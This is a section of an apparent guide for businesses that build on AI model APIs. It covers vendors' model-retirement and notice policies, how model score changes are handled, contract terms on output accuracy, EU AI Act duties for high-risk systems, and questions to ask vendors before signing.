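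## What notice and documentation vendors owe their customers

The forum's repair was easiest when the vendor still offered the old model, because the forum could switch back and compare the two. Vendors mostly set their own policies on how long they keep an old model and how much warning they give. From December 2027, EU law will add some duties for high-risk systems.

### How long a snapshot lasts

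OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give the terms for their own interfaces. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers Bedrock, Amazon's platform for models from many companies. Microsoft has a similar policy for its Foundry platform, and so does Google Cloud. The Google Cloud terms below are from May 2026.

| Vendor | Earliest retirement | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
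|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No minimum lifetime | 6 months, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | About a year after launch | 60 days | Fail |
| AWS (Bedrock) | The date on the model's card, if there is one | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the rest | Fail |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | 18 months after launch, or less for some companies' models | 60 days, 30 for previews | Go to a replacement or fail, depending on the deployment |
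| Google Cloud | Varies by model | None stated | Usually fail |

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 with 61 days' notice, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December, after 16 months.

Sixty days is plenty for an integrator that has kept its labelled inputs, since it only has to send them to the new model and choose a new threshold. An integrator with no labelled inputs has a much harder job. The shop in "Setting the threshold" needed about 11,400 labelled photographs to measure how many weapons it caught. Labelling that many would mean 190 a day over 60 days, or about 62 a day over six months.

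These commitments have exceptions. OpenAI and Microsoft can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on Bedrock and at least six months' notice before retirement. But the table on the same page shows only 34 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku in the Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore regions.

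Vendors also change these policies. AWS no longer promises 12 months for every new model, and GPT-6.1 Sol has no minimum period on Bedrock. Microsoft now sets retirement dates 18 months out, up from "typically one year out" in an earlier version of its policy. Dated copies of the policies are worth keeping, as are dated copies of score definitions.

Once AWS has scheduled a Bedrock model for retirement, a customer may lose access after 15 days without using it. This could surprise an integrator that keeps an old model only as a backup or for comparisons, though sending it the reference set every night should count as use.

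When Microsoft retires a version, it automatically moves standard deployments to the replacement. On 31 March 2026, for example, deployments of two GPT-4o versions began to run on GPT-5.1. Customers can choose the "NoAutoUpgrade" setting, which makes the deployment stop working instead. That is safer for a system that acts on untested scores without a person checking, provided someone is ready to respond when it stops.

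Notice periods for retirement don't cover every change a vendor can make. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026, and recommends its GPT-6 models for production instead. Anthropic removed the temperature, top-P and top-K settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a request to that version that includes them returns an error. Developers who adjusted the temperature to vary repeated answers can't do so with that version, whichever Claude model they use.

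### Whether a change in scores counts as a breaking change

A breaking change is one that can stop a customer's code from working. Vendors usually define it by the format of requests and responses. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI lists changes it considers compatible, such as adding a field or returning fields in a different order. The list doesn't mention scores. OpenAI warns separately that model behaviour can change between snapshots and advises customers to pin a version and run their own tests.

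Microsoft comes closest to promising stable scores. It says that the weights of a generally available Foundry model are fixed and that security patches don't affect outputs. If so, the same input should keep roughly the same logprobs until the model retires. The next version may give different ones, and the policy covers Foundry's model catalogue, not older services such as Azure Face.

Google has at least once treated a change in scores as something customers needed to prepare for. It announced the 2021 text-recognition update, with its 90-day trial, on a page that Google Cloud reserves for incompatible changes, forced migrations and other potentially disruptive events. But Google didn't commit to doing the same for future updates.

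None of the five policies treats a change in scores as a breaking change. A vendor can therefore give all the notice it promised without telling integrators what they most need to know, which is how the scores will change. OpenAI gave users of its old moderation model six months' notice, from 28 April to 27 October 2025. Its deprecation notice names the replacement but doesn't compare the two models' scores. At least one customer found out only by testing that the new model flagged about 100 times as many items.

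### What the contracts say about accuracy

The contracts leave customers to check the accuracy of outputs. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs and for evaluating the accuracy" of output for the customer's purpose. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* state that factual claims in outputs "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy", and require customers to tell their own users this. The warning seems to cover claims such as "I am 90% sure".

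The terms for beta services are stricter still. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, offer these services "as-is" and exclude any warranty that they will be free of errors or fit for a particular purpose. The same terms require customers to follow the documentation when using the API, so the documentation binds customers more clearly than it binds OpenAI.

If a shop finds that only 70% of photographs scored 0.90 show weapons, it probably has no claim against the vendor under terms like these, even if the vendor's documentation calls the score a probability. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but other customers should assume that they will bear any losses from wrong scores.

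### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits and identifying people by their faces at a distance. These uses do not include hiding customers' photographs or paying invoices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended text, shows that the Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based.

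Suppose a company sells recruitment software in the EU. The software uses a vendor's language model to score each application from 0 to 100, and hides applications that score below 40 from recruiters. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider of the high-risk system, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The model's vendor is a supplier.

Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics it used to measure this. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and give employers the information they need to interpret the output.

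Neither article requires calibrated scores. But if the software shows recruiters a "90% match", the company has to explain what that means. It can't simply copy the vendor's benchmark results, because they don't show how many suitable applicants score below 40. And if the vendor replaces the model, the accuracy stated in the instructions may no longer be correct.

The company needs the vendor's help with some of this, and Article 25 covers that help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article in July. The supplier of a model or component and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

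Under a separate rule, when someone turns an AI system already on the market into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that this duty doesn't apply if the original provider expressly ruled out such a change. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, but in practice a vendor that doesn't want high-risk customers can refuse to sign, and the integrator has to find another vendor.

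| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) | Integrator |
| Declare accuracy and explain the output in the instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | Integrator |
| Agree in writing on information and technical access (Article 25(4)) | Integrator and vendor |
| Hand over documentation, known failures and test access when a system becomes high-risk (Article 25(2)) | Vendor, unless it ruled out that use |
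| Follow the instructions and have competent people oversee the system (Article 26) | The integrator's customer |

An integrator that builds a high-risk system for its own use has both the first and last of these roles. The July regulation also made breaches of the two Article 25 duties punishable by a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure.

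None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model from the vendor counts as a significant change. If the recruitment company launches in November 2027 on a model with an 18-month life, it will have to switch models by about May 2029, and the switch might end its exemption.

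### Should vendors promise calibrated probabilities?

A promise that a score of 0.90 always means a 90% probability would save integrators much of the work described in earlier sections. The best argument against it is that no vendor could keep it, because calibration depends on the base rate, and vendors don't know each customer's base rate.

This is a reason for vendors to publish what they measured. The first section corrected scores from a test set in which half the photographs showed weapons. Under the same assumptions, the correction works for any test set. If $r_0$ is the share of true cases in the vendor's test data, $r_1$ the share in the integrator's traffic and $s$ a score that was calibrated on the test data, the corrected probability $p$ follows from

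$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{r_1/(1-r_1)}{r_0/(1-r_0)}$$

At the shop, where 10% of photographs show weapons, a score of 0.90 meant a 50% chance of a weapon. If only a fifth of the vendor's test photographs had shown weapons, the same score would mean an 80% chance. The shop can't make a first estimate without knowing that share, $r_0$, and the vendor can publish it without making any claim about other people's photographs.

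Vendors can also object that a promise to keep the old scale might delay the release of a better model, which usually spreads its scores differently. They can instead change the scores and tell customers how they changed. A vendor can run both models on the same inputs and publish a table of old scores and their new equivalents, much as Google did in 2021 with its graphs of error rates. A forum that knew on Monday that 0.80 would become 0.92 could have had its new threshold ready on Tuesday.

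Like quantile matching, such a table can't correct a change in how the model ranks posts. The vendor could publish separate tables for different languages or kinds of content, but it can't foresee every group that matters to a customer. Integrators would still have to test on their own inputs.

Vendors may withhold logprobs partly because they worry that customers will use them to copy their models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its service or to reverse engineer it, but a contract won't stop someone who is willing to break it. Documentation carries less of this risk than detailed scores do, because a description of the test data, a version identifier or a table of equivalent scores gives a copier very little to train on.

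Keeping the cut-offs behind a vendor's flags secret mostly inconveniences honest customers, because anyone with access to both the scores and the flags can already estimate the cut-offs. Publishing them could still help people get past a moderation service by aiming just below them.

On balance, vendors are right not to promise calibrated probabilities for everyone, but most of them should publish more than they do. AWS and Google have each already published some of these details, and the disclaimers in vendors' contracts reduce the risk of publishing more.

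### Questions to ask before signing

Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, but they can look for the answers in the documentation and run their own tests when an answer is missing.

- What exactly is the score meant to measure? If it is a probability, of what event?
- What data did you test it on, when, and what share were true cases? Can we see how often outputs at each score were correct?
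- At what score does your own flag switch on, and will you tell us if that changes?
- Which model name is fixed, and does every response include the version? Can the filters or hidden instructions around the model change while the name stays the same?
- What is the earliest date on which you can retire this version, and how much notice will we get? After that, will our requests fail or go to another model, and can we choose?
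- Will you warn us before the scores change, even if the format of the response doesn't? How long can we run both versions, and will you publish a comparison of their scores?
- Can you withdraw logprobs, the temperature setting or any other feature we depend on while this version is still available?
- Do your terms allow high-risk uses under the EU AI Act? If so, will you sign the written agreement that Article 25 requires, and what test results and access will it include?
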